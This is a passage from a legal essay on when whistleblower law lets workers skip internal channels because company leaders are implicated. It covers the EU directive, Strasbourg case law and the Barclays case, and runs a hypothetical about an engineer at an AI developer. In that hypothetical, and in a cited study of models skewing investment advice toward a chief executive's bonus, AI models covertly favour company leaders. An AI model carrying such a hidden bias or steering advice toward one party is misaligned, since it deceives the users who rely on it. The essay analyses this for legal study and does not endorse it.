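# When the law lets whistleblowers bypass internal channels because company leaders are implicated

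## Who can receive a report, and what changes when the leaders are accused

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing that they learned about through their work. Whistleblower laws protect these people from punishment by their employers because insiders often know of a danger before anyone else does. This protection depends partly on who receives the report. A worker who gives accurate information to a journalist may lose protection they would have kept by going to a regulator, and some laws protect a report to a regulator only if the employer has first had a chance to respond.

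Rules that send reports to the employer first assume that a company will want to solve a problem once it hears of it. That assumption is weakest when the wrongdoers run the company, because they may also control the staff who receive and investigate reports. The difficulty is acute at AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of what outsiders learn about these companies is what the companies choose to disclose. Employees are one of the few other sources. In 2024, several current and former employees of companies building the most capable models signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

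### The three recipients

A worker can report to the employer, to a public authority or to the public. The European Union's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines each route in terms that also suit other countries' laws. An internal report stays within the organisation, and an *internal channel* is the company's procedure for receiving and investigating such reports. An *external report* goes to a competent authority, usually a regulator, though it can be a judicial authority, the police, an anti-corruption agency or an ombudsman. *Public disclosure* means putting the information in the public domain. A worker can do this through a newspaper or a social media post, or by sending the information to an elected politician, a trade union or a campaign group.

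Many reports begin informally, when someone tells their boss about a problem at work. Waserman (2019), in *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe*, a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, described the ordinary chain of command as the route people use most.

A court applying a whistleblower law generally has to decide whether the law covers the subject of the report and whether the reporter took it to a permitted recipient. Under the EU directive, reporters must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the law's scope, and they must have used one of the three routes according to its rules. Bommasani and colleagues find similar conditions in existing protections elsewhere, which require an appropriate topic and an established reporting procedure. The topic requirement can be an obstacle in AI. They point out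 that many statutes concentrate on lawbreaking, while a company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The rest of this section assumes that the law covers the subject matter and that only the choice of recipient is in doubt.

Laws differ on whether a reporter must tell the employer before going outside the organization. An *employer-first rule* protects an external report only if the reporter told the employer first or an exception applies. Under *free choice of regulator*, the law protects an external report whether or not the reporter told the employer first. Laws that set an order normally also set *bypass conditions*, the facts or reasonable beliefs that allow a reporter to skip a channel and stay protected.

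### What protection consists of

Legal protection gives whistleblowers a remedy if they are fired and a defence if the company sues them, but it does not stop an employer from firing them.

The remedy is against *retaliation*, meaning harm done to someone because they reported. The EU directive lists fifteen forms of it, including dismissal, demotion, poor references, industry blacklists and psychiatric referrals. The cause is usually the hardest thing for the reporter to prove, since an employer will offer some other reason for the dismissal and has more resources to document it. The directive therefore shifts the burden of proof. Once the reporter shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation, and whoever caused the harm must prove justified grounds. A successful claimant can get full compensation and, depending on national law, their job back. The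 directive also provides for interim relief, because a dismissal may be difficult to reverse after long proceedings and the reporter may be ruined by then.

Reports often contain confidential information, so without this defence a company could sue someone who made an accurate report for breach of confidence or misuse of trade secrets. The European Union directive removes liability if the reporter reasonably believed that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. This protection covers copying documents in breach of contract and opening files that the person does not normally use, but hacking and physical trespass remain subject to criminal law. Reporters cannot waive these rights in an employment contract or an arbitration agreement.

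The necessity requirement limits how much an employee can disclose. An engineer who gave a regulator the written instructions for a secret training run could probably justify it, but publishing the model's entire source code alongside them would be much harder to defend. The recipient also matters, because the defence covers only disclosures that follow the law's rules on channels. An employee who may lawfully give a document to a regulator can still be sued for giving it to a newspaper too early.

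### The running example

In a hypothetical case used throughout the discussion below, an engineer at an AI developer finds that the chief executive and the head of post-training had a model trained to covertly favour the company's leaders. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of data. The model might, for instance, play down criticism of the leaders or tilt its business advice towards their interests, without any sign to users. The engineer has seen the written instructions and some of the training data but does not know whether the board of directors knew. The company's internal channel is run by a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive.

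The instructions are important because a model can favor its boss without being ordered to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company, all of which cost money at once and paid off later. The models had access to a document tying the chief executive's bonus to an income target, and the researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The recommendations shifted in ways that served the executive's personal interests, although nobody had told the models to do this. An engineer who had seen only a model's answers would therefore struggle to tell whether someone had secretly ordered the favoritism or it had arisen by accident in training. Written instructions prove that there was an order, so they are what an implicated executive would most want to find and delete.

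### How accused leaders can reach into an internal channel

An internal channel has four steps: receiving the report, investigating it, deciding what to do, and informing the reporter. Under the EU directive's minimum standards, the company must acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person or department follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgment. Only authorised staff may know who the reporter is. These rules are sensible, but the people who carry them out work for the company and, in the running example, for the accused.

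One example of this pressure began in 2016, when Barclays, the British bank, received an anonymous letter about a recent hire. The writer also questioned how the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that person at a previous employer. The *Final Notice* (2018) in which the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Staley describes almost day by day what happened after the letter arrived.

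An executive's first opportunity comes at intake, when they can learn that the report exists. The letter reached a Barclays board member and the compliance department on 21 June. Its author had marked copies for other directors but not for Staley. By 23 June, Staley had a copy, and two senior colleagues had asked him to address the board about it. He emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank that day.

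Good practice can make this worse. Waserman recommended that the people who receive reports answer directly to top management, so that senior managers could not plausibly deny knowing about them. This is a reasonable safeguard against middle managers withholding bad news, but in the running example it would send the engineer's report to the chief executive.

A report may also fail before it reaches any formal channel. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI. Kim alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The company did not immediately respond to requests for comment. By Kim's account, Musk, who ranked above Ba, wanted safety testing. The engineer in the running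 example has only the board above the chief executive, and cannot be sure of its support.

**Identifying the author.** Withholding a name does not help much if the content points to one person. For example, few people can open the instructions for a particular training run, and access logs would probably show who had. At Barclays, Staley asked the bank's security team on 28 June to find out who had written the letter. The next day senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him not to, and he stopped. On 11 July he told the security team that he had clearance, and the search resumed. Contacts in the United States established when and where the sender had bought the postage and what it cost. The security team then tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and never identified the author.

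Staley believed that the letter's author was an outsider acting from malice, and he misunderstood a call with the compliance department to mean that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing. The PRA fined him for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, and found that he had let his own interest in the complaint override his objectivity. An executive who knows that an accusation is true has a stronger motive to interfere than Staley had.

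**Investigation.** Whoever chooses the investigators and defines their task has much influence over what they find. In the running example, the chief executive could describe the complaint as a technical disagreement and refer it to the people best able to read the training data, who work for the head of post-training. Asking for progress reports is a milder form of influence. Staley asked for an update, and on 8 July, before the inquiry had ended, the compliance department told him that the recruitment allegations appeared unsubstantiated. The investigators had reached that conclusion by mid-September. The notice does not show that his involvement changed the result, and the PRA took no position on whether the allegations about the employee were accurate. Still, a clearance is less convincing when the accused has been following the inquiry, which also hurts an executive who is innocent.

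Keeping the accused uninformed indefinitely would be unfair, and the EU directive preserves their presumption of innocence, their right to be heard and their right to see the file. The practical issue is whether investigators can secure the evidence before the accused learn of the complaint. Waserman, drawing on an assessment by a network of whistleblower groups, warned that a corrupt organisation can use the three-month wait for feedback to intimidate the whistleblower or remove evidence. The Barclays case shows no sign of destroyed evidence. At an AI developer, though, three months would be ample time to delete the instructions and retrain the model. The leaders could then claim that any remaining bias is the unprompted kind that *Loyalty Capture* describes.

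**Decision and feedback.** Even if the investigators confirm the report, they need someone with the authority to withdraw the model and discipline those responsible. Below board level, that person is the chief executive, who could instead close the case for lack of evidence or accept a much narrower finding. The engineer would then receive a polite message and have no way to check it. Even a message saying that the company is still considering its response can comply with the directive. If the law opens the next channel only after the employer has failed to act, whoever writes these messages also influences when the engineer may use it.

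Barclays' internal controls worked in part. Compliance staff objected to the search, and when the board learned in early 2017 that it had gone ahead, the directors commissioned an investigation and notified the regulators. But this came months after the search had ended, even though the bank was closely supervised. The Associated Press' *UK authority fines Barclays CEO in whistleblower affair* reports that the regulators' combined fine was £642,430. According to the Bank of England, Barclays also had to report to its regulators every year, until the end of 2020, on whistleblowing cases that accused its senior managers. In effect, the regulators no longer relied on the bank alone to handle reports about its own leaders.

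### Four views on who should hear first

Supporters of an employer-first rule argue that the company is closest to the problem and best able to fix it quickly, so a worker should go elsewhere first only when a defined exception applies. Supporters of the EU's rule, which lets workers go straight to a regulator, reply that a worker should not have to risk using the internal channel, or prove that it would fail, before telling a public authority. Some would also make it easier for disclosures to the press to qualify for protection, because authorities can be compromised too. In Malta, Waserman noted, the authority designated to receive external reports was the prime minister's office. Others would keep the internal channel but make it independent of management, so that a report accusing the chief executive goes to someone the chief executive cannot direct or dismiss. California's frontier AI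 law, SB 53, only partly adopts this approach.

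## The EU rule: regulators at any time, the public on conditions

A law that requires workers to report to their employer first can make an exception for companies whose leaders are guilty. The worker then has to decide before reporting whether the exception applies, and a court decides afterwards whether the worker was right. Supporters of letting workers go straight to a regulator want to spare them this risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) makes that option the minimum standard for all 27 EU member states.

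Supporters worry mainly that people who are unsure how to report, or whether the law will protect them, may never come forward. The directive makes this point in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain the binding articles. There is some evidence that silence is common. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) cites a 2017 survey in which 81% of Europeans indicated that they had not reported corruption they had experienced or witnessed. In a public consultation the same year, 85% of respondents thought that workers rarely or very rarely raise concerns, because they fear the legal and financial consequences. The 5,707 people and organisations who replied chose to take part, so their views may not be typical. Neither figure shows that the order of reporting causes the silence, and the Commission used both to support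 a draft that put reporting to the employer first.

### Going straight to a regulator

Article 10 of the directive allows a worker to go to the authority either directly or after trying the internal channel. The worker does not have to give a reason for going directly. The general conditions for protection, set out in Article 6, are the same for both routes.

Article 7 takes account of the employer's interest by requiring member states to encourage workers to report internally before they report externally. This applies only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker "considers that there is no risk of retaliation". The duty falls on governments, so a worker who ignores the encouragement loses no legal protection. The retaliation condition depends on the worker's own opinion, so an employer cannot satisfy it by pointing to an excellent anti-retaliation policy. In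 the running example, the encouragement does not apply because the compliance officer answers to one of the accused and the engineer has good reason to fear for their job.

Recital 47 favours internal reports where they can work, so that information quickly reaches the people closest to the problem who can investigate and fix it. Recital 62 describes cases where this reasoning fails and a public authority would be better placed to act, such as when the wrongdoers include the "ultimate responsibility holder" at the worker's organisation. It also mentions hidden or destroyed evidence, urgent dangers to health or the environment, and workers who have valid reasons to expect retaliation, including after their identity is leaked.

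No article of the directive defines the "ultimate responsibility holder". The engineer's company could argue that its board of directors holds ultimate responsibility, that the board knew nothing, and that the engineer should have written to the chair. This could be a serious argument under an employer-first law, because the engineer does not know what the board knew. It fails under the directive, because recital 62 only illustrates why an authority may be the better recipient and ends by calling for the protection of external reporters "in all cases".

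The engineer would still have to argue that the directive covers the subject of the report. It applies to acts that break EU rules, or defeat their purpose, in listed areas that include product safety, consumer protection and personal data. A model secretly trained to steer its users might fall under consumer protection, though a company that buys business advice is not obviously a consumer. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society groups, warns in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that tying protection to specific areas of EU law may create legal uncertainty and discourage reporting. The "reasonable grounds" test in Article 6 reduces this problem, because an engineer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about the law's scope is still protected.

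Member states must write a directive's rules into their own law, so the engineer would normally rely on a national statute. Article 25 lets states treat reporters more generously than the directive does, but not less generously. Some national laws still restrict direct reports to regulators.

### How the Parliament removed the employer-first rule

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2018, proposed that workers should generally use the internal channel first, then the authorities, and the public only as a last resort. Workers who reported externally would have been protected only if they met one of six conditions. Some conditions were simple, such as that the employer had failed to act on an internal report or had no internal channel. Those most relevant to guilty leaders were vaguer. A worker could go straight to the authority if, given the subject of the report, the worker could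 not reasonably be expected to report internally, or if there were reasonable grounds to believe that using the internal channel could jeopardise an official investigation.

The Commission's 2018 draft recitals listed the involvement of the "ultimate responsibility holder" among the cases in which nobody could reasonably expect an internal channel to work. There, the phrase helped define an exception that a dismissed worker might have had to argue in court, and the worker would then have had to answer the company's point about an innocent board. The final law kept the phrase but gave it a different function.

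The Commission gave two reasons for having whistleblowers report to their employer first. The people who could solve a problem early would hear about it, and companies would avoid unjustified damage to their reputation from public disclosure. The second reason does little to justify restrictions on reports to regulators, because an authority can investigate in private and, under Article 22 of the final directive, must protect the identity of the accused while its investigation continues. Reputational harm is a better argument for conditions on going to the press, where the directive still imposes them.

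Most member states wanted a strict three-stage order starting with the employer, according to *EP and Council Agree on Directive Protecting Whistleblowers* in eucrim, a European criminal law journal. The European Parliament wanted workers to have more freedom, and the two sides argued about it until the end of the negotiations. The Parliament's Greens/EFA group objected that governments would have made workers fit "unclear exceptions" before they could safely approach a regulator. In *Breakthrough for whistleblowers as EU institutions agree on new law*, the group calls flexibility on this point crucial to the Parliament's agreement.

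Campaigners made the same demand. Eurocadres, a European trade union organisation for professionals and managers, collected more than 100,000 signatures in 29 days with the campaign group WeMove.EU, and handed over the petition on 4 March 2019. Two days later, the member states' ambassadors gave their negotiators more flexibility on reporting channels. The final negotiating session began on 11 March and led to an agreement early the next day. In *Whistleblower Protection platform largely welcomes EU agreement* (2019), WhistleblowerProtection.EU celebrated the removal of mandatory internal reporting, for which its members had lobbied. Agence Europe reported that the Parliament approved the deal on 16 April by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions.

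The timing does not prove that the petition moved the governments, though both the campaigners and the Greens had reason to claim a victory. eucrim also credits the Parliament with the change. The governments explained their position in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note to the ambassadors dated 14 March that recommended the compromise. It keeps the Commission's two arguments as grounds for encouraging internal reports, but adds that workers need to be able to choose the channel that best suits their circumstances and would keep their protection if they went directly to an authority. The governments thus accepted that the person who knows the workplace should choose, without having to justify the choice later.

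### Choosing an authority and handing over documents

An engineer may not know which authority deals with manipulated AI models, but Article 11 of the directive makes a wrong guess matter less. An authority that receives a report outside its powers must pass it securely to the competent one within a reasonable time and tell the person who reported that it has done so.

The engineer could also go to an EU institution or agency. Article 6(4) protects such reports on the same terms as reports to national authorities, if the body is relevant to the breach. The recitals name several bodies that already have their own channels, including the European Commission, the anti-fraud office and the agencies for aviation safety, medicines and securities markets. This could help a worker who suspects the national regulator is too close to an important local company.

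Article 16 forbids the authority to reveal the reporter's name, or any information from which others could deduce it, to anyone beyond the staff authorised to handle the report, unless the reporter consents. Without consent, the authority may disclose it only where national or EU law requires this and it is necessary and proportionate in an investigation or court case, for example to protect the accused person's right to a defence. The authority must normally warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing. The chief executive might therefore eventually learn the engineer's name lawfully, but later than if the engineer had gone to a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive.

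Companies often describe training methods as trade secrets. The reporter's defence against lawsuits in Article 21 covers trade secrets, and the authority may use or reveal them only as far as proper follow-up requires. However, the directive leaves national rules on classified information and legal privilege in place. The engineer could hand over the instructions for the secret training run, but would need separate legal advice before handing over a memo in which the company's lawyers discussed those instructions.

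### When a worker may go public

Article 15 of the directive protects a worker's public disclosure if any one of three conditions is met: a report to an authority has failed, there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or a report to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little chance of success.

A worker may go public after a failed report if the worker reported to an authority, with or without first reporting to the employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An internal report alone is not enough. An engineer who told the compliance officer and then waited a year in vain would still have to approach a regulator before using this route. The final text makes it easier to go to a regulator than the European Commission's draft did, but on this point it makes it harder to go to the press. The draft referred to workers who had reported "internally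 and/or externally", which left room to argue that an ignored internal report was enough.

The waiting time depends on the route. An employer has seven days to acknowledge a report, then three months from the acknowledgment to give feedback. If it sends no acknowledgment, the three months start when the seven days run out, so the company does not gain time by ignoring the worker. An authority also has seven days to acknowledge, and must give feedback within three months, or six in duly justified cases. Article 11 does not set a start date for the authority's feedback period, which could run from the report or, as with employers, from the acknowledgment.

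The table below shows how these periods apply to an engineer who first reports on 1 February 2027, assuming each recipient acknowledges the report on the last permitted day. Where the table gives two dates, the earlier is counted from the report and the later from the acknowledgment.

| Step | Straight to the regulator | Employer first, then the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the employer | None | 1 February |
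| Employer's acknowledgment | None | 8 February |
| Employer's deadline for feedback | None | 8 May |
| Report to the regulator | 1 February | 10 May |
| Regulator's acknowledgment | 8 February | 17 May |
| Regulator's three months end | 1 or 8 May | 10 or 17 August |
| Regulator's six months end | 1 or 8 August | 10 or 17 November |

A cautious engineer would wait for the later date in each pair. An engineer who goes straight to the regulator could then wait just over six months before approaching a journalist, and one who first gives the employer its full time to respond could wait nine and a half. The longer periods are realistic here because, according to the recitals, an authority may need six months due to the nature and complexity of the subject, and tracing a hidden bias to particular training data could easily qualify.

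The engineer does not have to wait out the employer's three months before contacting the regulator, and could report to both on the same day. Article 15 joins the two recipients' deadlines with "or", so an engineer who had reported to both might argue that the employer's inaction was enough to justify going public once the employer's own deadline had passed. That would be a risky basis for calling a newspaper, because Recital 79 ties the adequacy of the response to the duties of the public authorities, which must assess the allegations and end any breach.

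The passing of a deadline is not enough by itself either; there must also have been no appropriate action. Under Recital 79, this should be judged by objective criteria, so a worker's disappointment is not enough. An authority that investigated nothing would fail the test, but one with a serious investigation still under way after six months would probably pass. Closing the case can also be appropriate if the breach was clearly minor. The engineer may find this hard to judge from outside, especially if the authority gives little detail about what it has examined.

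**Danger to the public interest.** A worker may go public without reporting to anyone first if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". Article 15 gives emergencies and the risk of irreversible damage as examples, and the recitals add physical harm. The condition does not depend on whether leaders are guilty, so a junior manager's carelessness may meet it even where a chief executive's fraud may not.

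The engineer's case for using it is uncertain. A model that plays down criticism of its maker does harm gradually, and a regulator could still order the company to correct it. The case would be stronger if a hospital or an election authority were about to rely on the model, or if the company were about to publish the model's weights (the numerical values that allow anyone to run a copy), which it could not recall afterwards. The engineer would need some evidence of such a plan, since the test requires reasonable grounds as well as sincere alarm.

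The remaining condition for going public is the one workers with guilty leaders are most likely to use. The worker must reasonably believe that reporting to the authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or would have a low prospect of stopping or correcting the breach because of the particular circumstances of the case. Article 15's examples are cases where someone may hide or destroy evidence, or where an authority may be colluding with the wrongdoer or involved in the breach.

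### Whether guilty leaders are enough

On the most natural reading, the guilt of a company's leaders does not by itself justify going to the press. The words "in the case of external reporting" refer to what would happen if the worker went to the authority. A corrupt chief executive is a good reason to distrust the internal channel, but the law already lets the worker bypass it. If a competent and honest regulator is available, the engineer should go there. Recital 62 supports this reading, because it treats both a guilty chief executive and the risk of destroyed evidence as reasons why a public authority would do better than the employer.

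The case for going public under this condition is clearest when the authority is compromised. That could happen in the earlier example of Malta, where the prime minister's office received external reports. An engineer might also learn that the official responsible for AI companies was negotiating a job with the chief executive. But the worker would need facts about the regulator, because evidence against the company's leaders would not be enough.

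The directive's own text supports a serious counter-argument, because it defines retaliation as harm that occurs in a work-related context. A regulator does not employ the engineer, so the risk of retaliation after an external report must come mainly from the company. The risk to evidence also comes mainly from the company, since the people most likely to destroy the training instructions are those who wrote them. A regulator's formal request for training records would alert the leaders, who could delete the files and check the access logs to see who had opened them. On this view, the leaders' guilt matters because it makes an external report more dangerous and less likely to work.

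The wording of Article 15 allows this argument. It mentions a risk of retaliation, then a low prospect of success, then "the particular circumstances of the case". If that last phrase qualifies only the low prospect of success, any reasonable fear of retaliation after an external report would be enough. If it also qualifies the risk of retaliation, the worker must point to something specific.

The broad version is too permissive. Almost anyone who reports a powerful boss runs some risk of retaliation, so most such workers could skip the authority, and the careful timetable for failed reports would matter to very few of them. It is also unclear that going public reduces the danger. Workers who speak under their own names give up the confidentiality that a regulator must provide, and the leaders would learn of the report from a newspaper story at least as quickly as from an official letter.

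A middle reading fits the text better. The leaders' guilt can count as evidence, but the worker must connect it to why an external report would likely fail. The engineer would have concrete grounds to expect both retaliation and the loss of evidence if the head of post-training had already wiped the records of one earlier run, only three people could open the current instructions, and the regulator could not seize files without notice. The argument would be much weaker if the engineer had already copied the instructions, because the regulator could use the copy even if the leaders deleted the original.

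Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an interpretation that binds courts in every member state. National courts apply their own country's version of the clause, and the engineer's lawyer would have to check how they do so. An engineer who goes to the regulator first keeps protection under any of the readings, but one who goes straight to a journalist because the chief executive is guilty is protected only if a judge adopts the more generous reading.

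Under its second paragraph, Article 15 does not apply when a person gives information directly to the press under specific national rules that protect freedom of expression and information. Those rules then determine whether the source is protected. An engineer who posted the instructions on social media could not use this exception, because it covers only disclosures to the press. A worker would also have to check that the national rules cover employees of private companies.

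### The Commission's late evaluation

The directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how national laws had worked and whether the rules needed amending. The Commission missed that date. According to Nowers and Terracol's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026), the Commission began the evaluation in August 2025 and kept its public questionnaire open from 28 January to 22 April 2026. An earlier call for evidence had drawn 74 submissions, more than half of them from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences.

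The evaluation was still under way, almost a year late, when the Commission's expert group on the directive met in Brussels on 27 November 2026. The agenda included preliminary findings from the study supporting the evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice of the meeting from Slovenia's anti-corruption authority, Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije. The group also discussed the statistics on external reports for 2024 and 2025.

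The Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities, whose members receive external reports, wants the Commission to secure harmonised practice across the EU so that workers everywhere can report externally without telling their employer first. In its submission to the evaluation, it argues that internal channels may be unsuitable where management is implicated, and that too much emphasis on them may deter workers or delay the exposure of serious wrongdoing (NEIWA, 2026). These authorities have an interest in a larger role, and their submission gives no figures for how often accused managers have blocked an internal report. But they also see what happens when workers come to them late or find that national law does not protect them.

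NEIWA favours targeted amendments to the directive. Nowers and Terracol would rather leave the text as it is, because they fear that a revision meant to cut red tape could weaken it. They expect business groups to ask for the threshold at which companies must run an internal channel to rise from 50 workers to 250. That change alone would not remove the engineer's right to go to a regulator, which does not depend on the company having a channel. Their larger complaint is about enforcement. By April 2026 all 27 member states had passed laws to implement the directive. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) judged none of them fully compliant and found that the Commission had not yet taken enforcement action over the content of those laws.

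## The case for telling the employer first, and how the Strasbourg court limits it

The EU directive rejected the employer-first rule, but employers' organisations repeated the arguments for it when national parliaments wrote the directive into their own laws, and judges still give those arguments weight. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. It accepts that workers should normally raise a problem inside their organisation first, but it limits that principle. Its case law matters most to workers whom no whistleblower statute protects.

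### Why employers want to hear first

The employers' main argument is that internal reporting is faster. BDA's *Richtlinie zum Hinweisgeberschutz maßvoll umsetzen* (2022), a comment by the confederation of German employers' associations on Germany's draft whistleblower law, argues that a company can usually end a problem sooner than an authority, which must first investigate the allegation. It gives the example of workplace safety, where going through an authority could expose staff to a hazard for longer. In a statement to the German parliament, Thuesing also noted that internal reports often work faster because they reach the people nearest the cause. An AI company could withdraw a faulty model within hours, while a regulator might need weeks to work out how the company had trained it.

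Telling the employer first can also catch mistakes. Suppose the engineer in the running example has misread instructions that were part of an exercise in which researchers bias a model on purpose to see whether colleagues can detect it. Someone inside the company could clear this up in an afternoon. A regulator would have to open a case, and a newspaper might print the story before anyone had explained the exercise.

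Businesses fear the damage from such errors. BusinessEurope, a federation of national business associations, warns in *The EU proposal on whistleblower protection* (2018) that unfounded disclosures can have "disastrous reputational and economic consequences" and that sensitive information may reach competitors. DIHK, the umbrella body of German chambers of commerce, also cites harm to a company's image as a reason to look for an internal solution first in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2022).

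Employers also appeal to loyalty. The BDA says the employment contract obliges employees to give the employer the first chance to put things right. The DIHK adds that employees must tell the employer about important events so that it can prevent damage. But the engineer's contract is with the company, and the chief executive is its most senior employee. If the chief executive has secretly biased the company's product and exposed it to lawsuits, loyalty to the company is a reason to go over the chief executive's head.

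How well an employer-first rule works when company leaders are guilty depends on its exceptions, and the employers' organisations wanted different ones. BusinessEurope would have allowed external reports only where the company had "failed to take action without valid reasons", and complained that the Commission's draft had too many exemptions. Under that rule, the engineer would have had to tell the company and wait for it to fail to act, even though the chief executive gave the order. The DIHK proposed that workers should report internally unless they had well-founded indications that the company would not remedy the problem. The BDA accepted that a law could list cases in which workers may go straight to an authority, and pointed to recitals of the directive that cover guilty top managers. The engineer would probably qualify for an exception under either German proposal, but might have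 to prove it in court after losing the job.

The BDA also argued that an employer could use a works agreement or a simple instruction to require internal reporting first, because this would regulate the procedure and leave the protection intact. That is hard to accept, because the requirement would achieve little unless the employer could punish workers who ignored it, and punishing them would remove the protection.

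Some in industry opposed compulsory internal reporting. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe was "extremely concerned" that the Commission's draft might require it of some workers, and its *European Commission proposed directive on whistleblower protection* predicts that this would discourage reports. Social Europe's *Whistleblowers directive still needs to change* points out that the draft recognised only a company's dedicated channel, so workers who told their manager instead would have had no protection.

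German lawmakers eventually sided with the critics. The German Federal Bar, BRAK (2022), noted that a 2020 draft gave internal reports priority and that the later draft dropped that priority. BDA's *FAQ zum Hinweisgeberschutzgesetzes* (2023) tells employers that whistleblowers may now choose freely between internal and external channels.

### Six criteria, and the one about channels

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to pass on information. A state may restrict this freedom only where "necessary in a democratic society". Workers cannot sue their employer in Strasbourg, but they can complain there that the state failed to protect their freedom, though they must first go through the national courts. States sometimes have to protect it against private employers as well as public ones.

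In the European Court of Human Rights' *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the judges set out for the first time how they would decide whether a worker who disclosed confidential information deserved protection. They look at six criteria:

- whether the worker had other channels for the disclosure;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information is authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
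- whether the worker acted in good faith;
- the severity of the sanction.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights later widened the fourth criterion to cover all the harm a disclosure causes, including harm to clients and to public interests such as professional secrecy.

The Court expects a worker to report first to "the person's superior or other competent authority or body", and to go public only as a last resort, where reporting this way is clearly impracticable. It regards reporting through the internal hierarchy as, in principle, the best way to reconcile an employee's loyalty with the public interest. In two earlier cases, the Court found no whistleblowing because the employees knew about internal channels, had not used them and could not convincingly explain why.

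*Halet* allows exceptions to this priority. Internal channels must exist and function properly, and a worker may be justified in reporting externally first if the channel is unreliable or ineffective, if retaliation is likely, or if the information concerns the very essence of the employer's business.

The Court is less clear about regulators. The words "or other competent authority" in *Guja* seem to put a regulator on the same level as a boss. *Halet*, however, describes internal channels as having priority over external ones, and the Court uses "external" for newspapers as well as authorities. In *Gawlik*, a case about suspected euthanasia in a public hospital, the Court left open whether the applicant had to try every internal channel first. It referred to a Council of Europe recommendation that sets no order and lets the circumstances determine the best channel. An engineer who goes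 to a competent regulator therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who goes to a newspaper, but lacks the certainty that the EU directive offers.

### Four cases about going around the boss

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. In January 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters. In one, the deputy speaker of parliament asked the Prosecutor General to intervene personally in the case of four police officers under investigation for ill-treating detainees. The office dismissed Guja in March. The Moldovan government argued before the Court that the matter was not urgent, and that Guja should have gone to the top of his own office and then to parliament before going to the press.

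Guja answered that the Prosecutor General had known about the letter for about six months and had complied with it, and that he feared his superiors would hide or destroy the evidence. The judges unanimously found that Moldova had violated Article 10. Moldova had no rules on reporting wrongdoing at work, so Guja could have reported only to his superiors, and the Prosecutor General appeared to have yielded to the pressure. The government had not shown that parliament or the ombudsman would have been any more effective. The judges did not rule separately on Guja's fear for the evidence, so the case gives less support to a worker whose only reason for bypassing the boss is that evidence might be hidden or destroyed.

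Heinisch v. Germany (2011) concerned staff shortages in a nursing home run by a state-owned company. The Court held that even if a company has an internal channel, an employee may go outside the company if that channel is unreliable or ineffective. It counted in Heinisch's favour that she had not immediately gone to the media or handed out flyers to attract as much attention as possible. BMJV (2021), a draft law from the German justice ministry, explains that the Court found a violation of Article 10 but also affirmed employees' duty of loyalty and discretion.

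In Soares v. Portugal (2016), the Court found no violation. Soares knew about the internal channels but did not follow the chain of command, which denied a superior the chance to act on the allegations. The allegations also rested on rumour, without evidence, and the Court did not accept that Soares had acted in good faith. Because of these other failings, the case does not show that skipping a superior is enough by itself to defeat a whistleblower's claim. The engineer in the running example has the written instructions, which are much stronger evidence than rumour.

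Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for PwC, an accountancy firm that prepared tax returns for multinational companies. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, 14 of them tax returns, which later became part of the "LuxLeaks" revelations about corporate tax avoidance. PwC dismissed him and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000. In Strasbourg, nobody disputed his decision to go to a journalist. The Court accepted it because the tax practices were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so his superiors had no unlawful activity to stop. It reasoned that only disclosure outside the firm, if necessary to the media, could be effective. By twelve votes to five, the Court found that his conviction violated Article 10.

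The reasoning in *Halet* only partly fits the running example. Secretly favouring the company's leaders is not an AI developer's normal business, and a board that had never approved it might well want to stop it. *Guja* is the closer precedent, because there the person at the top of the hierarchy already knew about the wrongdoing and had gone along with it. *Halet* would be more useful if the company's entire leadership regarded the hidden bias as an ordinary commercial feature.

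### Greimers: an auditor who wrote to the supervisory board

The European Court of Human Rights' *Greimers v. Germany* (2026) concerns an employee who went over his managers' heads and lost. Markus Greimers worked in internal audit at a non-profit, city-owned company that runs several Munich hospitals. A management board runs the company and reports to a supervisory board, whose members include the mayor. Internal audit reports directly to the management board, helps it supervise the company, and has access to information about all of the company's activities.

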